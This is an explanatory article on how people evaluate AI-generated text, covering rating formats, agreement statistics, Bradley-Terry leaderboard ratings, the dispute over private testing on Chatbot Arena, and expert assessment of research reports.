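# Human evaluation of generated text: pairwise votes, small samples, expectations and revealing cues

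## How people are asked to judge generated text

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a computer program, or system, has written and record how good it is. The system may translate, summarise or answer questions. Most such systems now run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Researchers call the people who judge the text annotators, evaluators, assessors or judges; here, "raters" means all of them. Researchers use raters' judgements to compare systems and, increasingly, to check the automatic tools that also compare them.

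Human evaluation of generated text is fairly new. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, found that none of the 25 papers from the 1990 international conference on natural language generation included a structured quantitative test. By 2010, researchers in that field insisted on human evaluation, mostly with rating scales or rankings, while the wider field of natural language processing had switched to automatic scores.

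### Why researchers ask people at all

A cheap alternative to paying human judges is to compare a text with a reference, a model answer that a person has usually written. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures word overlap. It finds what share of the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the system's text also occur in the reference, with a separate share for each length. It then averages the four shares and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, is similar but gives more weight to how much of the reference appears in the system's text.

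Scoring an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer doesn't work for open-ended questions, because they have many good answers. For example, "No, wash it by hand" and "Never, because detergent strips off the oil coating" are both good answers to whether a cast-iron pan can go in the dishwasher, but they have no words in common. "Yes, it can go in the dishwasher" and "No, it can't go in the dishwasher" share most of their words but give opposite answers.

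Two studies show the limits of scoring text by word overlap. *RECOM* (2026) scored five models on 11,528 questions from the web forum Reddit. All five scored between 21.09% and 22.63% on single-word overlap, and even randomly mismatched answers scored 15.55% to 17.55%. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between BLEU and human scores for comments on program code, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

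Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, took about 900 items from Chatbot Arena, a website whose users vote between two chatbot answers, and had strong LLMs write five references for each. Users had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of cases. A large model trained to predict human preferences matched the users' choice about 76 to 78% of the time, and always picking the longer answer matched it 65.1% of the time. With a single reference from a weak model, BLEU fell to 60.9%, below the length rule. So word overlap carries a useful signal when the references are good and plentiful, though Chang and colleagues still needed human votes to establish this. Reiter objects more fundamentally that once a system writes better than the reference's author, closeness to the reference is no longer a merit. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*,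 report that researchers still treat human evaluation as the gold standard for long texts.

### A small study from start to finish

Suppose a kitchenware shop wants to know which of two chatbots, system A or system B, gives its customers more helpful answers.

The shop picks 20 questions from its customers' emails. Each question and its two answers make one item. The choice of questions limits the result. If most of them concern pans, the verdict may not hold for questions about knives.

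Next it recruits three raters, the most common number in the papers that Mei and colleagues read. Professional cooks would catch mistakes that shoppers miss. But in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) cite evidence that experts' judgements predict ordinary readers' reactions only to a limited extent, and they prefer larger groups of readers. Reiter mentions a newer risk with paid online workers, some of whom hand the task to an LLM.

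The instructions have to define "helpful", because people use even familiar words in different ways. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a survey that found the word "fluency" used for 15 different criteria. The shop writes a definition and gives each rater a few practice items, including one very good and one very bad answer, to settle their standards before the votes count.

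The screen shows the two answers side by side without names, and software randomly chooses which one goes on the left. Each rater also gets the items in a different order, because people tire and learn as they go. Van der Lee and colleagues consider random order enough in most cases. Covering every possible order would be more thorough, but even four texts have 24 orders. The shop asks only one question per item. If it had asked about accuracy and friendliness on the same screen, the two scores would probably have been correlated. Van der Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which the correlation between criteria shrank when raters judged each one separately.

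Each rater votes alone, for a total of 60 votes. The shop takes the majority on each item. A wins 12 items and B wins 8, so A's win rate is 60%. If the shop had collected scores, it could have averaged them instead. It could also have asked the raters to discuss each item until they agreed. *Tiny Moves* (2026) used a stricter rule, counting an error only when both experts had flagged it independently. This rule keeps out false alarms but misses errors that only one expert saw.

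### The same answers in six formats

The shop chose pairwise comparison, but it had other options. To the dishwasher question, system A replied: "Best to wash it by hand. Detergent strips the seasoning, the layer of baked-on oil that keeps the iron from rusting. If your pan has already rusted, it is ruined and you should throw it away." System B replied: "No. The detergent takes off the oil coating and the pan rusts." A's answer is fuller, but its last sentence is wrong, because the owner can scrub off the rust and oil the pan again. With two more systems, the replies could be ranked. C replied "Yes, any metal pan can" and D replied "Hand-wash only."

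| Format | The rater's task | One rater's possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Say whether every statement in the text is correct | A: no; B: yes |
| Direct rating | Score each text by itself for helpfulness, from 1 to 7 | A: 5; B: 4 |
| Pairwise comparison | Choose the more helpful of two texts, or a tie | A |
| Ranking | Put all the texts in order of helpfulness | A, B, D, C |
| Best-worst choice | Name only the most and the least helpful | Best A, worst C |
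| Error marking | Highlight each fault and grade it | A: one major error; B: one minor omission |

This rater has the same opinions in every row, yet A comes out ahead in four rows and B in two. The result depends partly on the choice of format and question.

Direct rating is the only one of the six that gives an overall level of quality for each text, but people use scales differently. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people scored captions for pictures. Their scores correlated with one another at only 0.65, although the average of all eight correlated with the established scores at 0.93. Averaging removes much of the personal variation if there are enough raters.

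Pairwise comparison avoids the rating scale, and many people find it easier, but it doesn't show how good either output is on its own. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of generated video, used pairs to judge the naturalness of speech but had raters score on-screen text one video at a time, because two videos full of gibberish would count as a tie in a pairwise comparison. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from six per prompt with four systems to 45 with ten, so researchers collect judgments on only some pairs and use a formula to work out the full ranking.

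Best-worst choice saves effort because naming the best and worst of four items fixes the order of five of the six pairs (*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, 2017). In the table, only the order of B and D remains unknown. Each item's score is the number of times raters called it best minus the number of times they called it worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested the method on 3,207 English words and phrases and got more reliable scores than a rating scale gave for the same number of judgements. They were measuring the sentiment of short terms, though, and long answers are harder to compare because the rater must keep four of them in mind.

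Error marking has become more common as systems have improved. Organisers of WMT, the annual machine-translation contest, went from ranking five outputs at a time to scoring single translations from 0 to 100. Gehrmann and colleagues report that once systems became good, human translations often scored below machine ones, while experts marking errors under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics put the human translations first. Part of the difference may come from using experts rather than from the new format. In the 2024 contest, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional translators highlighted passages and graded each error as major or minor. Such detailed work is slow and expensive. Gehrmann and colleagues cite one fact-checking protocol that took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 for a 300-word text.

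### When to trust the votes

A study is valid if it measures what the researchers mean to measure, and reliable if repeating it gives the same result. The shop's vote is reliable if three other raters would also favour A. It is valid only if the votes reflect helpfulness.

System A's answers are much longer than system B's, which threatens validity. Length is a confound here, meaning something other than quality that differs between the texts and affects the scores. The shop cannot tell from the votes alone whether raters preferred an answer for its advice or for its length.

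Blinding removes another kind of confound by hiding from raters which system wrote which text. In a double-blind study, the people who run the sessions don't know either, so nobody's expectations can influence the scores. Raters may also need to be shielded from others' verdicts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers who labelled the texts saw neither the models' names nor the scores an LLM had already given.

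Reliability is easier to quantify, using inter-rater agreement. Here are the votes of the shop's first two raters on the 20 items.

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

They agree on 14 items, or 70%. But two people voting at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

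κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each rater chose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. By chance, they would both choose A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and both choose B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a total chance agreement of 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For three or more raters, researchers use a related measure called Fleiss' kappa.

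The shop's kappa falls short of the rule of thumb in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which treats 0.6 as acceptable and 0.8 as strong. Van der Lee and colleagues found that most of the papers that reported agreement had values between 0.3 and 0.5. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that no such thresholds are universally accepted. They also need care because kappa can fall even when agreement rises, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Suppose A were so much better that both raters chose it 18 times out of 20, with their two exceptions falling on different items. They would agree on 16 items, or 80%, which is more than before, but chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa about −0.11. Van der Lee and colleagues advise reporting the plain percentage next to kappa, because the percentage is easy to interpret and kappa rests on overly restrictive assumptions.

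High agreement among raters does not show that their judgements are valid. Three raters who always pick the longer answer will agree perfectly, whatever its quality. James points out that tight deadlines can raise agreement by pushing raters into superficial judgements, and that low agreement may reflect a text that sensible people read differently.

### People as the yardstick for LLM judges

Human votes are now also used to check LLM judges, which are language models that take the rater's place. An LLM judge can score thousands of texts for the price of a few human sessions. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found that 46% of the 2025 papers on generated text in their sample used LLM judges and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of that year's papers checked a judge against people.

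Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe the usual way to check an LLM judge. Several people label a sample, researchers merge their labels into one "gold" label per item, the judge labels the same items, and the researchers count the matches. The sample can be small, as in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which compared three LLM raters with 19 undergraduates on 40 mathematics questions. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human raters on 20 datasets. One model's agreement with people, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.84 on an instruction-following test to below zero on some safety datasets. Those models are now old, but the paper's warning that people and LLMs may agree because they share a bias still applies.

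Mistakes in human labels can lead researchers to pick a worse judge. If raters label 100 answers as right or wrong and make 10 mistakes, a judge that is correct on all 100 will match them on only 90. A judge that makes the same 10 mistakes and no others will match them on all 100, so the researchers will pick the worse judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a way to correct the judge's measured error rates if the raters' own error rates are known. The correction assumes that, for answers of the same true quality, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the raters', an assumption that a shared bias would violate.

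When both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers, a forced choice makes each rater pick one, and people and LLMs may pick differently. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial LLMs judge whether online comments were toxic. The LLM that did best on the usual check performed 34% worse than the one the team chose after allowing for several reasonable answers.

Land and Bikel (2026) observe in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that the labels in published test sets stay fixed after release and pass into later test sets, mistakes included. These mistakes are hard to identify with certainty. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) re-examined suspect items in a well-known set of human preferences. One LLM judged 191 labels wrong, but three LLMs unanimously judged only 38 wrong.

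The shop's 60 votes could mislead it, or a judge tuned on them, in several ways. Any formula that turns votes into a ranking makes assumptions about how people vote. A single question about overall helpfulness doesn't record why A won or that it gave bad advice about rusty pans. Twenty items and three raters may be too few to tell A's lead from luck. A rater who has never owned such a pan may miss the error and judge the answer by its length and polish. The shop's staff may hope that A wins and let the raters sense it, and the raters have their own beliefs about what chatbots can do. If raters see a reference or someone else's score beside the answer, they may rely on that before they have weighed the answer itself.

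## How pairwise votes are turned into a ranking

The kitchenware shop had only two chatbots to compare, so it could just count the votes. Counting doesn't work when there are ten systems and raters have seen only some of the pairs, because some systems may have been compared with weaker systems than others were. Researchers then fit a statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, that gives every system a rating. Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, also uses this model for its rankings.

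### The case for choosing over scoring

Choosing between two texts is easier than scoring them because the rater doesn't have to remember, for a whole session, what separates a 5 from a 4 or a 6. Raters also don't need to share a scale. If a lenient rater gives system A a 6 and system B a 5, and a strict rater gives them a 3 and a 2, both would still vote for A in a pairwise comparison.

Finally, a pairwise vote can record differences that are too small for the rating scale. A rater may give two good answers a 5 each, because neither deserves a 4 or a 6, and still prefer one when they appear side by side. This matters more as systems improve and most of their answers get one of the top two or three scores.

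### From votes to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a strength, written π, which can be any positive number. A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A has strength 16 and B has strength 9, A should win 16 votes out of 25, or 64%. Strengths of 32 and 18 would give the same prediction, since only the ratio matters.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths into points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A system's rating R is 400 × log₁₀(π), plus any constant that makes the numbers convenient. Putting this into the first formula gives:

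P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A system's chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance, a 100-point lead means 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. The shop's system A, which won 12 of 20 items, would be about 70 points ahead of system B.

Suppose system A beats system B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats system C in 64 of 100 votes. Each winner is about 100 points above the loser, so A is about 200 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. This is useful when there are too many pairs to compare directly. Arena listed 427 models in November 2026, which makes 90,951 possible pairs, and voters never compared many of them.

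But suppose the researchers do collect 100 votes on A against C, and the result is 50-50. No set of ratings can match all three results exactly, so the computer finds the ratings that make the whole set of votes most probable. With those ratings, each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which is 114 for A, 100 for B and 86 for C. A is about 33 points above B, and B is about 33 points above C.

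| Pair | Actual share of votes | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64% | 55% |
| B against C | 64% | 55% |
| A against C | 50% | 59% |

The model's predictions are wrong for all three pairs, but the ranking is still A, B, C and looks as orderly as before. Someone has to compare the prediction for each pair with the votes to notice the problem.

People often call these ratings "Elo scores", but Elo's method is different. It updates the ratings after every game and awards more points for a surprising win. Recent games therefore count most, which makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but not for a language model that stays the same. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Chatbot Arena, that the site started with Elo and later switched to Bradley-Terry, which uses all the votes at once.

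The fit can also fail outright. If system A wins every vote, raising its rating always improves the fit, so no finite rating is best. If no system in one half has been compared with any system in the other, the votes provide no way to place the two groups on a common scale.

### Where the assumptions fail

The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a single rating and predicts every pairing from those ratings. It therefore can't represent cycles, because if A is favored over B and B over C, A must also be favored over C. Majority votes can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose Mia cares most about accuracy and ranks the systems A, B, C. Tom likes short answers and ranks them B, C, A. Zoe goes by tone and ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Bradley-Terry gives all three systems the same rating and predicts an even split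 for every pair, although every pair had a winner.

The model also assumes that votes are interchangeable, regardless of who cast them or what the prompt was. However, the type of prompt affects the results. According to Arena (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general text ranking by 7 points on November 22, but by only 1 point on prompts about software and IT services. Those prompts supplied about 3.1 million of the 9.2 million votes, so the overall rating depends a good deal on how many programmers use the site.

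The mix of prompts changes over time too. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. They also cite a count of the site's conversations, 33,000 in all, in which dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

Such changes do the most damage when some systems leave the board early. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four invented systems and two tasks. System B beat system D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% on the other. The early votes came mostly from the first task and the later ones mostly from the second. When all four systems stayed for all 2,000 votes, the ranking reflected the votes from both tasks. When D left halfway, A and D ranked too low, and B and C too high. The simulation shows that this error can happen, but not how large it is on a real leaderboard, because Singh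 and colleagues picked the win rates themselves.

The basic formula has no place for ties, and how researchers handle them changes the ratings. Suppose A gets 40 votes, B gets 30 and another 30 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides gives A 55% of the wins and a lead of 35 rating points. Throwing the ties away gives A 57% and a lead of 50 points.

Arena publishes its ranking with and without ties. In a November 2026 version with ties, the leader had 1,526 points from 4,273 votes. Without ties, it had 1,550 points from 3,309 votes. The top eight places stayed with the same companies, but a Google model fell from ninth to tenth.

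### A high rank is not a high standard

The number 1,527 means nothing by itself, because adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. Even if all of the shop's candidate chatbots wrongly told customers to throw away their rusty pans, one of them would still come first. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that most evaluation selects the best model, whereas finding serious faults requires describing how good that model is.

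Ratings from different leaderboards are not comparable either. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on Arena, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first for general text with 1,527 points, but fourth for building web pages with 1,769 points. The report also notes that the ratings measure user preference, not absolute ability.

Even with a big rating gap, the lower-rated model can win a substantial share of votes. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, had 1,305 points on the text board, 222 fewer than the leader. The formula predicts that users would still prefer its answer to the leader's 22% of the time. The rating alone isn't enough to determine whether this is because many prompts are too easy to separate the two models, because users miss the small model's mistakes, or because its answers really are better that often.

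### Four methods, the same eight texts

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans*, Popp, Keck and colleagues tested whether choosing between answers and scoring them give the same results. If so, the choice of method would only be a matter of cost. They ran the test at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute. They gave four LLMs a short passage from the institute's internal website and asked them why the institute conducts listening tests. The models were GPT-4, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Luminous Base, all now old. Each model produced 20 answers, and the researchers kept one of the best and one of the worst.

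Twenty people then judged the eight texts, five people per method. Three groups answered ten questions about honesty, comprehensibility and narrower qualities such as fluency, while the best-worst group judged only honesty and comprehensibility. Popp and colleagues used the results to estimate how many raters a proper comparison of the four models would need, and its cost at €12 an hour.

| Method | Minutes per person | Raters needed | Estimated cost | Order of the models |
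|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 26 | 32 | €169 | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral |
| Yes/no | 33 | 382 | €2,492 | GPT-4, Llama, Luminous, Mistral |
| Best-worst choice | 38 | 285 | €2,179 | GPT-4, Mistral, Llama, Luminous |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 299 | €3,673 | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama, Mistral |

Pairwise comparison took the longest because eight texts make 28 pairs, and raters answered ten questions about each pair. That meant 280 choices, compared with 80 scores for direct rating. Each choice was quicker, taking about 13 seconds on average compared with about 20 for a score, including the time for instructions. Some of that speed may have come from carelessness, since three of the five people found the task tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim.

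GPT-4 came first under all four methods, even though some other model's good text beat GPT-4's good text under each of them. GPT-4 won because its bad text was still a sensible answer, while the other models' bad texts were nonsense. Luminous's bad text, for example, was just a list of the letters A to E.

Below first place, the order depended on the method. Popp and colleagues found no correlation between the pairwise and the best-worst rankings of the models. With four models, it is easy to check why. There are six pairs of models, and the two methods agree on the three pairs that include GPT-4 and disagree on the other three, so the agreements and disagreements cancel out. (The paper's text puts Mistral last under every method, but its table of best-worst scores puts it second, and the reported correlation of zero only works with the table.)

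This is a very small study, with one question, eight texts and five raters per method. Popp and colleagues say it is too small to compare the models meaningfully. The estimates of how many raters each method needs come from the same few people, so the large cost advantage of direct rating could shrink in a larger test. It's also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the methods and how much from different people using each one.

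### How a public leaderboard works

The shop used three raters, but anyone who visits Arena's website can vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.

According to Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking. Some models come up more often than others, so Arena reweights the votes to stop this from affecting the scores. Reweighting can't make programmers' votes represent those of people who don't visit the site.

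Arena has also extended the formula to correct for known biases. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and since May it has counted those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, visitors in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. The term for position in effect gives the left-hand model bonus points before the formula predicts the vote, and the fit estimates the size of the bonus together with the ratings. A similar correction adjusts for length and formatting, and Arena publishes a separate ranking without it.

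Here is part of the top ten for the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, as IT之家 reported it. The last column is calculated from the ratings using the Elo formula.

| Place | Model | Rating and margin of error | Votes | Leader's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52% |
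| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 54% |

The ratings of the top ten models span 26 points. With that gap, the formula predicts that someone comparing the first and tenth models would prefer the tenth 46% of the time. Three Claude models ranked seventh, eighth and ninth even though their ratings all rounded to 1,503.

Very few votes separate the top places. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points, which was the leader's entire lead over second place. If about 43 of the leader's 4,262 votes (1%) had gone the other way, the first two models would have been level. Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model to show this uncertainty. In November 2026, the range was apparently first to third for the leader, third to tenth for the model in fourth place,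 and fourth to twentieth for the model in ninth place. News reports about who is "number one" usually omit these ranges.

### The dispute over private testing

In April 2025 Meta released a family of models called Llama 4, and one of them did very well on Chatbot Arena. But the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clear that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and they promised to tighten their rules.

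Later that month Singh and colleagues published their critique, based on data from 2 million votes on 243 models. The paper discloses that several of them work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. Their main finding was that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they liked best. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and 10 from Google.

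Submitting several versions of a model and releasing the highest scorer inflates the score, even if all the versions are identical. Different visitors with different prompts vote on each copy, so some copies score higher by chance. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

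They also simulated how much a company could gain. The paper reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions in the text but about 100 points for only 10 versions in a summary box.

Arena disputed much of this in a written reply. It said that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. It also said that the simulation's result depended on how widely the versions' scores varied, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Arena calculated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in after release. It added that any company could test privately, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models.

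The two estimates can be reconciled because they imply different amounts of variation between versions. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 versions should score almost two standard deviations above the average, so the critique's gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. Arena's gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies a standard deviation of about 5, which is roughly what luck alone would produce after 3,000 votes. Arena's estimate therefore suits versions that are nearly identical, while the critique's suits versions that really differ in how much visitors like them.

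When versions do differ, Arena can reasonably argue that a good test should find the best one. But "best" here means best liked by Arena's visitors, and the Llama 4 episode shows that a company can aim for that directly. Even Arena's smaller figure of 11 points, an advantage that lasts at least until enough new votes arrive, is more than the 7 points that separated first place from second in November 2026.

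Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, was disappointed by the operators' first response on social media, which stressed that they publish scores only for models that companies release. He thought this missed the point, because a company can still test dozens of models, release the winner and leave the other scores unpublished.

Singh and colleagues also objected that the site shared its data unevenly. When visitors vote on a company's model, the company can see what they asked. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with publicly downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena replied that the paper undercounted open models.

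Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. The copy trained without any won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival model on a test set built from Arena prompts. The copy whose training mix was 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test was slightly lower. Arena objected that an LLM, rather than people, had judged the comparisons. That is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but the result still suggests that a model can get better at Arena's kind of prompt without getting better in general.

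The third complaint was that models disappeared without notice. The site had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that it had almost stopped showing to visitors. Open-weight models were more likely to be among them. Such rarely shown models keep the rating they got on older prompts, as system D did in the simulation.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. Under its current policy, it publishes a list of retired models, and once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it or withhold the score. If a company tested a model privately before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. Arena has not adopted two other proposals from Singh and colleagues, who wanted it to publish every private score and strictly limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three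 at a time. Companies can still test several versions, subject only to the site's capacity, and receive the results privately.

Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of about $1.7 billion, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. By June its paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026), *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the ranking calculations but not the private tests.

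Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. This ranking also takes into account what users do, such as whether they download the finished file, ask the agent to try again or express disapproval.

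## What an overall preference does not tell

A vote for the better of two texts combines several judgements. One text may be more accurate and better sourced, while the other is more complete, sticks to the question or reads more easily. Researchers see only which text the rater chose, not how the rater weighed these qualities.

For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists check an LLM's answers about the scientists' own papers. One answer described how a team had tested an array of microphones before using it. The scientist called the answer "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main test, which had taught the team the most about improving the array. A vote for or against the answer would not record that judgement. The final schema has 20 kinds of error in seven groups, and the scientists disagreed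 about which kinds mattered most.

Researchers can partly reconstruct what goes into an overall score. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of online workers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and another group score the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misreporting the source text lowered it much less. This may be because the raters cared less about accuracy or because they missed some of the errors, and the overall score doesn't show which.

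### How raters can agree on every quality and still disagree

Suppose Nora and Sam compare two guides to restoring a rusty pan. They score each guide on five qualities from 1 to 5 and agree on every score, but they weight the qualities differently.

| Quality | Guide A | Guide B | Nora's weight | Sam's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 5 | 40% | 20% |
| Completeness | 5 | 3 | 20% | 40% |
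| Relevance | 4 | 4 | 10% | 10% |
| Sourcing | 2 | 4 | 20% | 10% |
| Style | 5 | 3 | 10% | 20% |
| **Nora's total** | 3.5 | 4.1 | | |
| **Sam's total** | 4.2 | 3.6 | | |

Nora chooses B and Sam chooses A, even though they agree completely about what each guide is like. Anyone who saw only their votes might think that one of them had been careless. In a larger study, the winning guide would depend on whether the researchers had recruited more people like Nora or more like Sam.

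Real raters may not add up qualities this neatly. Some would reject any guide with a dangerous mistake, however complete it was. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) therefore assumes only that a higher score on one quality never lowers the overall score. Kitch and Shah applied this assumption to reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference whose reviewers score each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution before giving an overall rating. They used all the reviews to estimate a common rule for turning the three scores into a rating. Using a simplified model of how the conference decides, they calculated that nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer followed that rule. Some of those reviewers may have had good reasons that the three scores don't cover, so the 16% may not all come from reviewers weighting the three qualities differently.

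People can also disagree about whether more of a quality is better. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) measured five features of mathematical proofs written by LLMs in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, and they think only one of the five should be increased or decreased for every reader alike. An expert may like a very short proof while a student needs the steps in between, so the two would choose different proofs even though they agree about which is shorter.

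### Five experts and 600 pairs of reports

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested how much overall preferences reveal about long research reports. Their employer, the Allen Institute for AI, has a test called ScholarQA-CS2, in which an LLM judge scores reports on computer science questions. The judge gives four scores:

- coverage, the share of necessary points that the report includes
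- relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they accompany
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

The average of the four is the report's overall score. Researchers usually check such a judge against people's overall preferences, and Hwang and colleagues asked whether that check is good enough.

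They hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. For each question, an expert read reports from three systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes. Two of the six systems were the institute's own. Each ranking of three reports gives three pairs, so 200 questions produced 600 pairs, and two experts judged each pair.

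The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, counting it as a disagreement when one chose a report and the other called a tie. Hwang and colleagues report that half credit for such cases would raise the figure to 82.9%. That can't be quite right, because half credit on all of the remaining 45% of pairs would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit would fit the reported figure, and would mean that the experts picked opposite reports on about 17% of pairs and that most of their disagreements were between a preference and a tie.

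The researchers then compared the experts' preferences with the judge's scores, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau was 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for individual reports. On pairs where both experts agreed, it rose to 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for reports.

Much of the disagreement between the experts and the judge was about Elicit, a research tool that the experts ranked fifth and the judge ranked second. Their final rankings put 11 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order, and three of the four exceptions involve Elicit. Without Elicit, tau for systems was 0.70. The researchers had put all reports into one format to hide their source, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports look worse.

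A ranking of systems can be fairly good even when single judgements are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If each vote has a 60% chance of favouring the better system, and the votes are independent, a majority of 101 votes will favour it about 98% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove errors that voters share, such as a liking for long reports.

### Asking about each quality separately

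In two further rounds, the experts scored each quality themselves before ranking the reports. In the first, four of them chose 20 existing questions in or near their own fields, which made them "near-experts". In the second, all five wrote 25 new questions on topics they knew intimately, which made them "deep experts". For each quality, the table shows how often the judge's score favoured the same report as the expert's overall choice, and how often it favoured the same report as the expert's own score.

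| Judge's score | Near-experts: overall choice | Near-experts: same quality | Deep experts: overall choice | Deep experts: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

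The contrast is largest for coverage. The judge's coverage score matched the experts' own judgments of coverage on about 60% of pairs, but would have seemed nearly useless if checked only against overall choices.

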